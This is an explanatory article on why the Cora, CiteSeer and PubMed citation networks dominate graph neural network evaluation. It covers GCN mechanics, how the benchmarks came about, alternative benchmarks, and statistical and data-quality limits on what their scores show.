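# Why citation networks dominate the evaluation of graph neural networks, and what that hides

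## Graphs, graph neural networks and the node prediction task

A graph is a set of objects and the links between them, and a graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. It computes a representation of each object from the object's own attributes and those of the objects linked to it. Social networks, road maps and the web can all be represented as graphs, and in *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019) list product recommendation and traffic forecasting among the uses of GNNs. But researchers have mostly tested GNNs on networks of scientific papers linked by citations. In *GraphLand*, Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024) call three of these networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) by far the most popular datasets in the field, and object that they cover only one rather narrow application.

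### Nodes, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges, with each edge joining two nodes. In a citation network the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Citations have a direction, but common practice discards it. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) records the same link between two papers whichever one cites the other. The links are recorded in an adjacency matrix A, a table with one row and one column per paper, which holds a 1 where two papers share a link and a 0 everywhere else.

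Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. For a paper in Cora, the list has 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed dictionary, with a 1 if the word is present and a 0 if not. Stacking these lists gives the feature matrix X, with one row per paper. A node's label is the property to predict, which for a paper is usually its subject.

In node property prediction, a model is given the whole graph, the features, and the labels of some nodes, and predicts the labels of the others. The task is called node classification if the label is a class, such as a paper's subject, and node regression if it is a number, such as the average speed of traffic on a stretch of road. Heindl (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks for Node-Level Predictions*, separates both from edge-level tasks, where the output describes a link, and from graph-level tasks, where one output describes an entire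 graph, such as a molecule.

Most machine learning methods treat their examples as independent, but the papers in a citation network depend on one another, and this dependence is useful. A paper on neural networks tends to cite other papers on neural networks, a tendency called homophily, so the papers around it are evidence about its subject even when its own words are ambiguous.

### One layer of a graph convolutional network

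Most GNNs use this evidence through message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fits at least eight earlier models into a single message-passing scheme. At each step, every node v has a representation h_v. For each neighbour w, the network computes a message from h_v, h_w and any features of the edge between them, then sums the messages into m_v. An update function combines h_v and m_v into the node's new representation. Training adjusts both the message and update functions. Summing the messages lets the network handle nodes with any number of neighbours in any order, unlike pixels in an image, which have a fixed number of neighbours in fixed positions.

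The graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced is a particularly simple case. One layer is the formula

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H W)

and its symbols have these meanings:

- H holds the current representations, one row per node. In the first layer H is the feature matrix X. H′ holds the new representations.
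- A is the adjacency matrix with self-loops, which are 1s down the diagonal that link every node to itself. Without them a paper's own features would drop out of its update.
- D is a diagonal matrix of degrees. The entry for a node is the number of its links, self-loop included.
- W is a matrix of weights, the only part that training changes. All nodes share it.
- σ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

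For a single node i, the formula divides the representation h_j of the node itself and of each neighbour by √(d_i d_j), where d_i and d_j are the two degrees, then adds up the results, multiplies the sum by W and applies σ. According to Heindl, without the division, repeated layers would inflate the numbers, and nodes with many links would count for as much as nodes with few.

Suppose a paper P has links to three others, Q, R and S, and the only feature is how often the word "neural" occurs in the abstract. P and Q have three links each, R has eight and S has fifteen, so with self-loops the degrees of P, Q, R and S are 4, 4, 9 and 16.

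| Paper | Feature | Degree | Divisor √(4 × degree) | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 |
| S | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 3.0. If the weight W is 0.5, the product is 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged as the new value for P. With a weight of −0.5, the product would be −1.5 and ReLU would change it to 0. The word occurs twice as often in S as in Q, but the two contribute equally because S has many more links. A plain average of the four features would have been 4.25 before applying the weight. On Cora, the same calculation uses 1,433 features at once, and Kipf and Welling's W turns them into 16 new numbers per paper.

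Kipf and Welling's full model stacks two such layers. The second takes the output of the first as its H and replaces ReLU with a softmax, a function that converts each paper's final numbers into probabilities over the possible subjects. Take a chain of papers P–Q–T–U, with no other path between them. After the first layer, the representation of Q includes T's features, while that of P includes only its own features and those of its direct neighbours. The second layer adds Q's new representation to P's, and with it T's features. U's features have only reached Q, so once training has fixed the weights, changing every word in U would leave the prediction for P exactly the same. A third layer would bring U's features to P, and in general K layers reach K steps. They got their best results on the three citation networks with two or three layers, and found that beyond seven, training could become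 difficult unless extra connections carried each layer's input forward to its output.

### The same network without edges

Removing the adjacency and degree matrices from the formula leaves H′ = σ(HW), which is a layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network whose output for a node depends only on that node's features. In the worked example, it gives P the value 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, whatever the features of Q, R and S are. The removed matrices have no trainable parts, so an MLP and a GCN of the same depth and width have the same number of weights, and a difference between their scores comes from the edges.

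Kipf and Welling ran this comparison, measuring accuracy as the percentage of test papers whose subject the model predicts correctly. On Cora, the MLP scored 55.1 and the GCN 81.5. Accuracy rose from 46.5 to 70.3 on CiteSeer, but only from 71.4 to 79.0 on PubMed. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar contrast at two depths. Using the edges raised accuracy from 53.1 to 70.8 per cent with one layer, and from 55.9 to 79.8 per cent with two. A single round of averaging over neighbours thus produced most of the gain.

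The gap is more informative when the two models are closely matched. If a researcher tunes the GNN carefully and the MLP hastily, part of the gap reflects tuning. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) trained all their models with the same procedure and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The gap on Cora was 23.3 points, compared with 26.4 in the original paper. Bazhenov and colleagues match the models in their code by building each GNN from their MLP, with neighbourhood aggregation blocks swapped in. Even when the models are perfectly matched, the gap measures only what the edges add to the available features through one particular way of combining neighbours. A gap of zero could mean that the edges are irrelevant to the label, that they repeat what the features already contain, or that averaging is the wrong way to use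 them.

### Splits, settings and scores

Any such score depends on which labels the model had during training. Researchers divide the labelled nodes into training, validation and test sets. An optimiser uses the training labels to fit W, adjusting the weights step by step so that the model gives these nodes' true classes a higher probability. Researchers use the validation labels to choose settings such as the width of the hidden layer, and often to decide when to stop training. They use the test labels only to compute the final score.

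The label rate is the number of training nodes divided by the total number of nodes. Yang and colleagues drew 20 training papers per class and 1,000 test papers from each citation network, and Kipf and Welling added 500 validation papers. Cora has seven classes, so a model learns from 140 labels among 2,708 papers, a rate of 5.2 per cent. PubMed has three classes, so it learns from 60 labels, a rate of 0.3 per cent. More than a thousand Cora papers belong to none of the three sets, so their labels go unused, but the model still uses their words and citations. Other benchmarks put at least half of all nodes into the training set. Bazhenov and colleagues consider both low and high label rates realistic, since organisations differ in what they can spend on labelling.

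A random split assigns nodes to the training, validation and test sets by chance. A temporal split assigns them by date, so the model trains on earlier nodes and is tested on later ones. The standard split of ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, is temporal. *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as using papers up to 2017 for training, those from 2018 for validation and those from 2019 on for testing. A temporal split is closer to practice, where labels exist for past nodes and the model has to make predictions about later ones. It is also usually harder, because later nodes may differ from earlier ones in their features, labels and pattern of links.

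Whether a node is in the graph during training is a separate choice that does not depend on its date. In the transductive setting, the test nodes and their edges are present during training, and only their labels are missing. Cora is used this way, so if a labelled paper cites a test paper, a GNN uses the test paper's words at every training step. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their edges are absent until testing, as when a company trains a fraud detector in June and applies it to accounts opened in July. A GCN can work in either setting because W applies to any node with the same kinds of features. A method that learns a separate vector for each node has no vector for a node that arrives later. An MLP uses only the features of one node at a time, so its score is the same in both settings. Yang and colleagues, like many earlier writers, use "transductive" and "inductive" for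 types of method. Bazhenov and colleagues use them for what the graph contains during training, which is the sense that matters for a benchmark.

Accuracy works well when no class is very rare. If one account in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that labels every account legitimate is 99 per cent accurate but detects no fraud. The usual measure for such yes-or-no tasks is average precision. To compute it, one ranks the test nodes by predicted score, finds for each positive node the share of positives among the nodes ranked at or above it, and averages these shares. For numerical labels the common measure is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the test-set mean. A perfect model has an R-squared of 1, and always predicting that mean gives 0. R-squared can also be negative. Bazhenov and colleagues report negative values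 for constant predictions under temporal splits, where the average among earlier nodes can be a poor guess for later ones.

### Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed

The three datasets are small by current standards. The counts in the table come from Yang and colleagues, and the numbers of features from Kipf and Welling.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | What the features are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
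| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | Presence or absence of each dictionary word |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | Presence or absence of each dictionary word |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | Word weights (TF-IDF), higher for words that are frequent in the paper and rare elsewhere |

Cora and PubMed each cover a narrow subject. According to NetSet, a collection of graph datasets, all the Cora papers are about machine learning. The PubMed papers are all about diabetes, and LINQS, the research group that distributes the dataset, lists their three classes as experimental, type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

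Published counts differ slightly between sources. Hackage's *algebraic-graphs-io-0.5*, the documentation for a library that loads such datasets, lists 3,312 papers for CiteSeer, 15 fewer than the table. For Cora, PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.Planetoid*, the dataset page of a widely used GNN library, lists 10,556 edges, about twice the usual 5,429, because the library stores each link once in each direction. Half of 10,556 is 5,278, which is still 151 below the usual figure because two papers that cite each other become one undirected link, and perhaps also because repeated entries were removed. Shchur and colleagues keep only the largest connected component, the biggest group of papers in which a chain of links joins every pair. Two articles that report scores on "Cora" may therefore have used slightly different graphs.

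## How three citation networks became the standard test

Cora and CiteSeer began as search engines for scientific papers, and the graphs named after them are small extracts from their collections. Over almost twenty years, several groups of researchers used the data for their own purposes, the last of which was testing graph neural networks.

### From search engines to test data

Giles and colleagues presented CiteSeer in 1998 as an automatically compiled citation index. The system gathered papers from the web, parsed their reference lists and identified when differently formatted references referred to the same paper. Readers could then follow citations between papers, or rank papers and authors by number of citations.

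Cora offered a similar service. *Automating the Construction of Internet Portals with Machine Learning* (McCallum, Nigam and colleagues, 2000) describes a public website with more than 50,000 computer science papers. A crawler started from the home pages of university departments and laboratories and learned which links tended to lead to papers. Other programs extracted titles, authors and references and matched the references to papers. A text classifier placed each paper under one of 70 topics and was right 66 per cent of the time, which its developers considered close to how often people agree with one another. They wanted computer scientists to use the site but also hoped to supply datasets for machine learning research. The Cora graph has about a twentieth as many papers as the portal had in 2000.

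Some researchers used such data to test whether a document's links help a program classify it. In *Link-Based Classification*, Lu and Getoor (2003) fitted logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to both the content of documents and the links around them. They tested it on collections of web pages and of citations, and links improved accuracy in every case. In 2008, Sen and colleagues published an article on collective classification, in which a program predicts the labels of linked nodes together, so that each prediction can draw on the others. Shchur and colleagues name that article as the source of Cora and CiteSeer, and a 2012 paper by Namata and colleagues as the source of PubMed. The 2012 paper also concerned collective classification, specifically how to choose the nodes whose labels are worth acquiring.

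Researchers therefore first used all three networks in machine learning to study how links help classification. They had good reason to pick graphs in which links do help, so any method that uses edges probably has an advantage on these three.

Older methods already did quite well on the three networks. Kipf and Welling compared their GCN, on which much of the modern field builds, with Lu and Getoor's iterative classification algorithm from 2003. The algorithm first classifies every paper from its words alone, then reclassifies each paper from its words and its neighbours' current labels over ten rounds. It scored 6.4 points below the GCN on Cora, 5.1 below on PubMed and only 1.2 below on CiteSeer.

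### How one split spread

The fixed division into training and test papers dates from 2016, when Yang and colleagues needed data for their method, Planetoid. It learns a vector for each node that helps predict both the node's label and the nodes around it. They downloaded the three citation networks from the LINQS website and described them as "text classification datasets". They used the citation networks for only one of their three tasks. The other two were extracting the names of medical entities from text with DIEL, a graph of almost 4.4 million nodes, and classifying entities in NELL, a graph of 65,755 nodes and 210 classes that they built from a knowledge base.

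Kipf and Welling wrote that they "closely follow" this set-up. They kept the same training and test papers and retained NELL, but left out DIEL. For the citation networks, they tuned their model's settings on Cora alone and used them for the other two. Later researchers narrowed the set of datasets further. In 2018 Shchur and colleagues noted that a number of models had been tested only on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and only on the 2016 split. Their list of training procedures shows that MoNet and GAT, two prominent successors of the GCN, used training, validation and test sets of exactly the same sizes as the GCN's.

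Yang and colleagues and Kipf and Welling cite Sen and colleagues for all three networks. Four years later, *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) and *Wiki-CS* (Mernyei and Cangea, 2020) instead credit Yang and colleagues with proposing or introducing them. PyTorch Geometric still loads the three under the name Planetoid. Many users therefore encounter the graphs as a ready-made test for neural networks, with no sign of the search engines or the earlier research on links behind them.

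### Five explanations

The best-documented reason researchers keep using these networks is that they need results they can compare with earlier ones. Kipf and Welling took the accuracy of every competing method except iterative classification from the 2016 paper, which gave them published scores for five methods. Anyone who chose other graphs would have had to rerun and tune every competing method. Shchur and colleagues blame the field's evaluation problems partly on researchers replicating earlier settings because people see them as standard. Nobody has measured how much the need for comparable results explains the choice of these networks, but researchers' own descriptions of their experiments show that it plays a part.

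Bazhenov and colleagues suggest that the three networks spread "perhaps" because Kipf and Welling's foundational paper used them. The timing fits, since Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, date the field's reliance on the three from the arrival of models like the GCN. But appearing in that paper was not enough to make a graph standard. NELL appeared in both the 2016 paper and Kipf and Welling's, and the GCN scored 66.0 per cent on it against 61.9 for the best rival. NELL still dropped out of the usual set, possibly because it was more awkward to handle, with 61,278 features per node after preprocessing and a single training example per class.

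The same authors also believe that the main cause was the open availability of citation data. This is plausible, since anyone can read a paper's reference list, while banks keep their transaction records private. But other network data was open as well. Bazhenov and colleagues made six of their fourteen datasets from open sources that GNN researchers had rarely or never used, including a 2012 dataset from the social network Pokec. For these they had to define or extend the features and labels, and in some cases construct the graph. The citation networks already had edges, features and labels, which may explain their wide use better than open availability does.

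The three graphs are also small, so experiments on them run quickly and need little memory. Training a GCN took Kipf and Welling 4 seconds on Cora, 7 on CiteSeer and 38 on PubMed. Shchur and colleagues averaged over 100 splits with 20 random starts each, which meant 2,000 runs per model on every dataset. At four seconds a run, that would take a little over two hours on Cora. By contrast, a GCN that processes all of ogbn-products at once, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, needs a graphics card with 33 gigabytes of memory, three times what Hu and colleagues regard as common. They also report that methods for training on a large graph piece by piece had received much less attention because most people were working with tiny graphs. Small size alone does not explain why these three became the standard, since Amazon Photo, a graph that Shchur and colleagues introduced in 2018, has fewer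 than half as many nodes as PubMed and has not displaced it.

The explanation with the least direct evidence is software libraries. A researcher can load Cora in a line or two of code, and people who publish new datasets evidently think this convenience matters. Hu and colleagues wrote loaders for PyTorch Geometric and its main alternative, the Deep Graph Library, and Bazhenov and colleagues have had their datasets added to PyTorch Geometric. No one seems to have measured whether researchers use a dataset more once a library includes it. The dates suggest that libraries sustained the habit more than they started it. The complaint by Shchur and colleagues is from 2018, and the papers that present the two libraries are from 2019, although the software may have circulated earlier.

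These causes could easily reinforce one another. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe "the Cora-fication of datasets" and path dependency, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. They assert this path dependency without testing it. They study graph clustering, which groups nodes without using labels, so the habit of using Cora has spread beyond the task for which Yang and colleagues made their split. The paper's own benchmark of twelve datasets keeps Cora as a basic check and includes three larger citation networks.

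### The case for keeping the same data

Delarue and colleagues criticise the reliance on three networks but say it is defensible because new datasets take time and effort to create, and because old and new methods can be compared fairly only on the same data. If each paper used different graphs, a higher score could reflect an easier dataset rather than a better model.

Researchers who reuse Cora avoid the work of building a new dataset, which is easy to underestimate. Mernyei and Cangea wanted to use Wikipedia's categories as labels for its articles, but its 6 million pages had about 1.5 million categories, most of them very narrow and inconsistently applied. They used an existing tool to merge these into 10,000 prominent categories and looked through the list for a subject with few errors. The candidates were branches of biology, US states and branches of computer science. They sampled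 20 pages from every class of each candidate and found problems in all three. They cleaned up the computer science data by dropping some categories and blocking some of the merges by hand.

Still, using the same data does not by itself make scores comparable. According to Shchur and colleagues, the original GCN trained for at most 200 passes over the data and stopped early if the validation results worsened. GAT could train for up to 100,000 passes, and MoNet ran on Cora for up to 3,000 without early stopping. Anyone who copied the three published scores into one table was therefore comparing training procedures as well as models. Delarue and colleagues add two problems that grow with time: models may come to fit the particular datasets, especially when everyone trains on the same nodes, and a lack of variety in the datasets can hide where a model fails.

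### Early attempts to widen the set

Shchur and colleagues introduced four new graphs in 2018, mainly to make comparisons between models more reliable. Amazon Computers and Amazon Photo link products that customers often buy together. Their features are words from product reviews, and the label is the product category. Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics link researchers who have written a paper together, with keywords from their papers as features and their most active field as the label. Two of the four graphs still come from academic publishing, and all four still take their node features from text. Bazhenov and colleagues count only three applications across these graphs and the original three.

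Wiki-CS, from 2020, was more explicitly meant to move beyond citation networks. Mernyei and Cangea objected that the three standard graphs came from one domain and had similar structure, and that different studies used different training splits. Their graph has 11,701 Wikipedia articles, 216,123 links and ten classes. They fixed a test set of half the articles and published 20 training splits with it, so that results would not depend on a single split. Three GNNs ranked in much the same order as on the citation networks, which Mernyei and Cangea took as evidence that these GNNs are good general-purpose methods.

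That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. Wiki-CS has about 37 links per article, against 4 per paper in Cora, so the comparison does show that the ranking holds despite a large change in the number of neighbours. But in both datasets the nodes are documents about computer science, the features come from their text, and the label is the topic, so the result is weak evidence about a graph of bank accounts or road segments.

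The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), also from 2020, was a far larger project. Hu and colleagues assembled fifteen datasets, five for predicting properties of nodes and the rest for predictions about links or whole graphs. They gave each dataset a fixed split and provided common evaluation code and public leaderboards. They considered Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed unsuitable as benchmarks because the datasets were too small, were split inconsistently and contained faults such as duplicate papers.

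| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | What the graph records | Basis of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | Citations among computer science preprints | Date |
| ogbn-papers100M | 111,059,956 | 1,615,685,872 | Citations among papers from many fields | Date |
| ogbn-mag | 1,939,743 | 21,111,007 | Papers, authors, institutions and fields of study, including citations | Date |
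| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 61,859,140 | Amazon products that customers buy together | Sales rank |
| ogbn-proteins | 132,534 | 39,561,252 | Biological associations between proteins | Species |

Even ogbn-proteins has 49 times as many nodes as Cora, and ogbn-papers100M has about 41,000 times as many. The splits are also more realistic, since each tests a model on later papers, less popular products or other species. But the range of subjects widened much less. The first three graphs in the table all come from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications. Bazhenov and colleagues count all three as academic citation networks and ogbn-products as another co-purchasing network, and conclude that OGB did not significantly expand the range of applications.

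The two groups are partly counting different things. Hu and colleagues sort their data into the domains of nature, society and information. Their five node datasets cover all three, with ogbn-proteins in nature, ogbn-mag in information and the rest in society. This scheme puts a citation network and a shopping network in the same domain but separates two graphs from the same publication database. Counting applications is more informative for someone who wants to know whether a model will work on a new application, and by that count only ogbn-proteins was new.

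### How much researchers use them now

Researchers who say the three networks dominate generally don't give a count. Bazhenov and colleagues call them by far the most popular, Mernyei and Cangea call them the most commonly used, and Delarue and colleagues write that evaluation has predominantly relied on them. All of them were presenting a new dataset or a rival method, which gave them a reason to stress the point. The claim is probably right, because they worked independently and agree, but they don't say whether the networks appear in half of all papers or nearly all.

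The largest attempt to measure the use of graph datasets is Ritzert's *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which used language models to collect published scores. Ritzert started from a set of graph-learning papers, including several that introduced newer benchmarks, and followed citations in both directions. One model screened titles and abstracts for relevance. Another matched tables of results to datasets and copied the scores, leaving out special settings such as attacks on a model or training on very few examples. On 15 October 2026 the collection held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

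To check the process, Ritzert compared its output with ten papers annotated by hand. Of the results it recorded, 99.2 per cent were correct, but it found only 63.9 per cent of those it should have, mainly because it was too strict about whether a paper's set-up matched the standard one. The scores in the collection are therefore reliable, but its counts of how often researchers use each dataset are less so, particularly if some datasets come in more non-standard versions than others. The collection also excludes papers without a public preprint, which make up about a fifth of those at the three largest machine learning conferences. Because it started from papers on newer benchmarks, the sample may over-represent authors who know of the alternatives.

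The trends it shows are mixed. Use of the TU datasets, an older collection for graph-level prediction, has fallen. Use of the old non-homophilous graphs, such as Texas and Squirrel, in which neighbours often have different labels, has risen despite well-known flaws. Of the 2025 conference papers that report results on at least one of five groups of benchmarks, 42.4 per cent use these graphs, the second-most-used group. This shows that published criticism and available replacements are not enough to retire a dataset, although the percentage does not measure the use of Cora, CiteSeer or PubMed.

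There seems to be no published count of the papers that used the three citation networks in 2025 or 2026. Ritzert reports none, but the leaderboard lists results by dataset, so someone could estimate the number from it.

Papers often understate the performance of older methods, which weakens the argument for keeping the same datasets so that scores stay comparable. In 67.1 per cent of the papers Ritzert analysed, at least one score was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already reported for the same method. Suppose one paper gives a GCN 70 points, another gives it 75, and the best method of any kind reaches 80. Using the higher score closes half of the GCN's gap to the best method. On citation datasets, such a correction would close at least half of the gap for 26.2 per cent of the outdated scores, compared with 75.0 per cent on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a suite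 from 2022.

Using familiar data may thus have kept reported scores somewhat closer to their true level. But the difference may have other causes, since a single underreported GCN result accounts for much of the newer suite's figure. Ritzert also found fewer outdated scores on OGB and credits its public leaderboard, where authors can look up the best known results. A newer set of graphs could have such a leaderboard from the start.

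## What a score on a citation network establishes

Kipf and Welling's GCN predicted the right subject for 81.5 per cent of the 1,000 test papers in Cora. Researchers use figures like this to support at least four claims, each of which depends on something the figure does not show.

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model can label other papers in Cora | The test papers are a fair sample of the unlabelled ones, and their recorded labels are right |
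| The method works on other citation networks | Words and citations indicate a paper's subject about as well there as in Cora |
| The method beats its rivals on graphs in general | The methods keep the same order when the application, structure and features change |
| One trained model works on new graphs | The new features and classes fit the model, and the patterns it learned still hold |

Claims about a method usually allow for retraining it on each graph. Reusing a trained model on a new graph is much harder. A GCN trained on Cora cannot run on CiteSeer, because its first weight matrix takes 1,433 features per paper and CiteSeer has 3,703. It can also predict only Cora's seven subjects. A Cora score is not evidence that a trained model transfers to other graphs, since the training and test papers come from the same graph.

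A method's advantage on one citation network may not carry over even to another citation network. Shchur and colleagues tested models on both Cora and Cora-Full, an extended version with 18,703 papers in 67 classes. On Cora, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, narrowly beat the GCN, by 81.8 per cent to 81.5. On Cora-Full, GAT scored 51.9 per cent and the GCN 62.2. They had chosen each model's settings on Cora and CiteSeer, so GAT might have done better with settings chosen for the larger graph. But anyone who picks a method for a new citation network by its Cora score also risks picking the weaker one.

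The score directly tests only the claim about other papers in Cora. How well it tests that claim depends on the number of test papers, which papers were assigned to each set, and the quality of the data.

### Sampling error

The standard split from 2016 gives each of the three networks a test set of 1,000 papers. If a model is right on a share p of a large population, its accuracy on n papers drawn at random has a standard error of

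√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.815 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.815 × 0.185 / 1,000) = 0.0123, or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 79.1 to 83.9. For the GCN's scores on CiteSeer and PubMed, the standard errors are 1.4 and 1.3 points.

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of papers. If the aim is only to estimate the model's accuracy on the 2,568 Cora papers outside the training set, the error is a little under 1 point, because the test set contains 39 per cent of them. If the aim is to estimate accuracy on machine learning papers more widely, even 1.2 points may be too low. Linked papers share much of their input to a GNN, so a model may get whole clusters of them right or wrong together. A test on 1,000 linked papers would then give less information about accuracy than a test on 1,000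 unrelated ones.

Many published improvements are about as small as these errors. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zou, Jia and colleagues, 2019) lists a published Cora score of 83.0 for GAT, 1.5 points above the GCN. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 papers, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

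In fact both models labelled the same papers, which allows a more precise comparison. Papers that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only those on which one model is right and the other wrong. Suppose GAT alone is right on 45 papers and the GCN alone on 30. GAT is then 15 papers, or 1.5 points, ahead, and the standard error of that lead is

√(45 + 30 − 15²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0086

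or about 0.9 points, roughly half the earlier figure. If the numbers were 20 and 5, the lead would be the same but its standard error would be only 0.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The more two models agree, the smaller the difference that a shared test set can detect. The calculation needs both models' predictions for every paper, however, and a table of accuracies does not contain them.

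### What happens when the split changes

Published scores often come with a standard deviation, such as 81.9 ± 0.8. Many studies calculate it by training the model several times on one split, with different random starting weights for each run. It shows how much the score depends on the starting weights, but every run trains on labels from the same 140 papers and tests on the same 1,000 papers. More runs would give a more precise average for that split but no information about other splits.

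Shchur and colleagues ran four GNNs on the 2016 split and then on another random split with sets of the same sizes. Two of the four were MoNet, which learns how to weight a node's neighbours from their position in the graph, and GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. The version of GraphSAGE they used keeps the largest value of each feature among the neighbours.

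| Model | Cora, 2016 split | Cora, other split | CiteSeer, 2016 split | CiteSeer, other split | PubMed, 2016 split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

GAT led on Cora and CiteSeer with the 2016 split, and the GCN led on both with the other split. On PubMed the GCN fell from first place to joint last, and its score dropped by 9.5 points, although repeated runs on the 2016 split had a standard deviation of only 0.5. Only 60 of PubMed's 19,717 papers have training labels, so the score depends heavily on which 60 are chosen.

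The PubMed score of 69.5 is an extreme example, nearly three standard deviations below the GCN's mean of 77.8 across 100 random splits (standard deviation 2.9). GAT led the GCN by 0.9 points on the first Cora split and trailed it by 1.1 on the second, but models that close will often swap places by chance. GraphSAGE came last on both splits of Cora and CiteSeer, several points behind the others, so larger differences did survive the change of split.

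The full experiment was designed to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its training. Every model had two layers, the same optimiser and the same stopping rule. Each model's settings were chosen for the best average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer, after a search over the same kinds of settings with the same cap on the number of weights. The splits had 20 training and 30 validation nodes per class, with all other nodes in the test set. The GCN, GAT and MoNet scored within 0.5 points of one another on Cora, 0.7 on CiteSeer and 0.9 on PubMed. Across all eight datasets, the GCN, the oldest and simplest of the four models, had the best average rank.

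GAT did worse overall partly because its training sometimes failed. On Amazon Photo, 138 of its 2,000 runs ended below 40 per cent accuracy, though its median accuracy was close to that of the other GNNs. The settings came from two citation networks, and they may have caused these failures more than the model did. Either way, the experiment gives little evidence that GAT or MoNet improved on the GCN for these three networks. It does support the much larger gap between GNNs and methods that ignore the edges. On Cora, that gap was many times the variation between splits.

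Reusing a single split causes a further problem that grows as more researchers use it. Shchur and colleagues argue that it favours whichever model overfits the most. Suppose twenty models all have a true accuracy of 81.5 per cent and their test errors are independent. The best of them would be expected to score about 2.3 points above its true accuracy by luck, and its designers would be the most likely to publish. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller, and drawing new splits reduces it further.

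### Label words, duplicates and wrong labels

More splits do not help if the data is faulty. Hu and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the papers in Cora "leak information between their features and labels" and that 1 per cent are duplicates. For CiteSeer the figures are 62 and 5 per cent. They take all four figures from Zou and colleagues, who traced the papers to their original titles and abstracts.

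Leakage usually means that a model has information about the test answers that it would lack in real use. Here it means that a paper's features include the name of its class. Cora's dictionary consists of words that occur at least ten times in the collection, and its compilers did not remove the class names. Of the papers labelled "reinforcement learning", 61.8 per cent use those words in the title or abstract. The share is 21.1 per cent in the "rule learning" class and 87.4 per cent in CiteSeer's "agents" class.

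Whether this leakage is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Someone sorting new papers by subject would have their abstracts, so a classifier can legitimately use the phrase "reinforcement learning" as evidence. Such words aren't always reliable either. Zou and colleagues found the word "theory" in 84 papers in Cora's theory class and 224 papers in other classes. An MLP, which takes all these words as input, classifies only 55.1 per cent of the test papers correctly. The leakage is a bigger problem for anyone using Cora as a stand-in for other graphs, because the features of a bank account, for example, don't include the word "fraud".

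To reduce the problem, Zou and colleagues built refined versions of both networks. They removed the duplicates and replaced the word lists with numerical summaries of the text from pretrained language models or word vectors. On the original CiteSeer, with 1,827 training labels, two GNNs that sample neighbours, ASGCN and FastGCN, scored 79.0 and 78.6, ahead of GAT at 77.8 and the GCN at 77.4. On the refined version, GAT led with 76.5, and the other three scored between 74.7 and 75.1. The comparison is imperfect because the features changed completely, the training set was slightly smaller, and they adjusted GAT's settings for the new data. Still, it suggests that when models' scores differ by only about a point, their ranking depends on how the text is encoded.

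Duplicates do little harm on the standard split. A duplicate mainly helps a model when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, which rarely happens with so few training papers. In CiteSeer, 161 entries are copies of 80 papers. About 48 of them would fall in a random test set of 1,000, and only one or two of those would have a copy among the 120 training papers. But some researchers train on 60 per cent of the nodes, and then nearly 3 per cent of the test papers would have a copy in the training set, which is enough to matter when models differ by a point. A copy can also be misleading, since some duplicate pairs had different labels.

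Wrong labels are harder to find, because someone has to read the papers. In *GraphCleaner*, Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023) describe a program that picks out likely errors for a person to check. It uses a trained GNN to estimate which classes tend to get mixed up, then deliberately changes some labels in the same pattern. A second model learns to recognise the altered nodes by how well each node's label agrees with the labels and predictions around it. They applied the program to PubMed, Cora, CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv and read the 30 most suspicious papers from each. On average, 39 per cent were clearly or probably mislabelled. This figure does not estimate the error rate across the full datasets, because the program selected the papers most likely to be mislabelled.

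A program like this also treats disagreement with the neighbours as a sign of error, so deleting everything it flags would bias the graph towards agreement between neighbours, which suits a GCN. Checking by hand guards against this.

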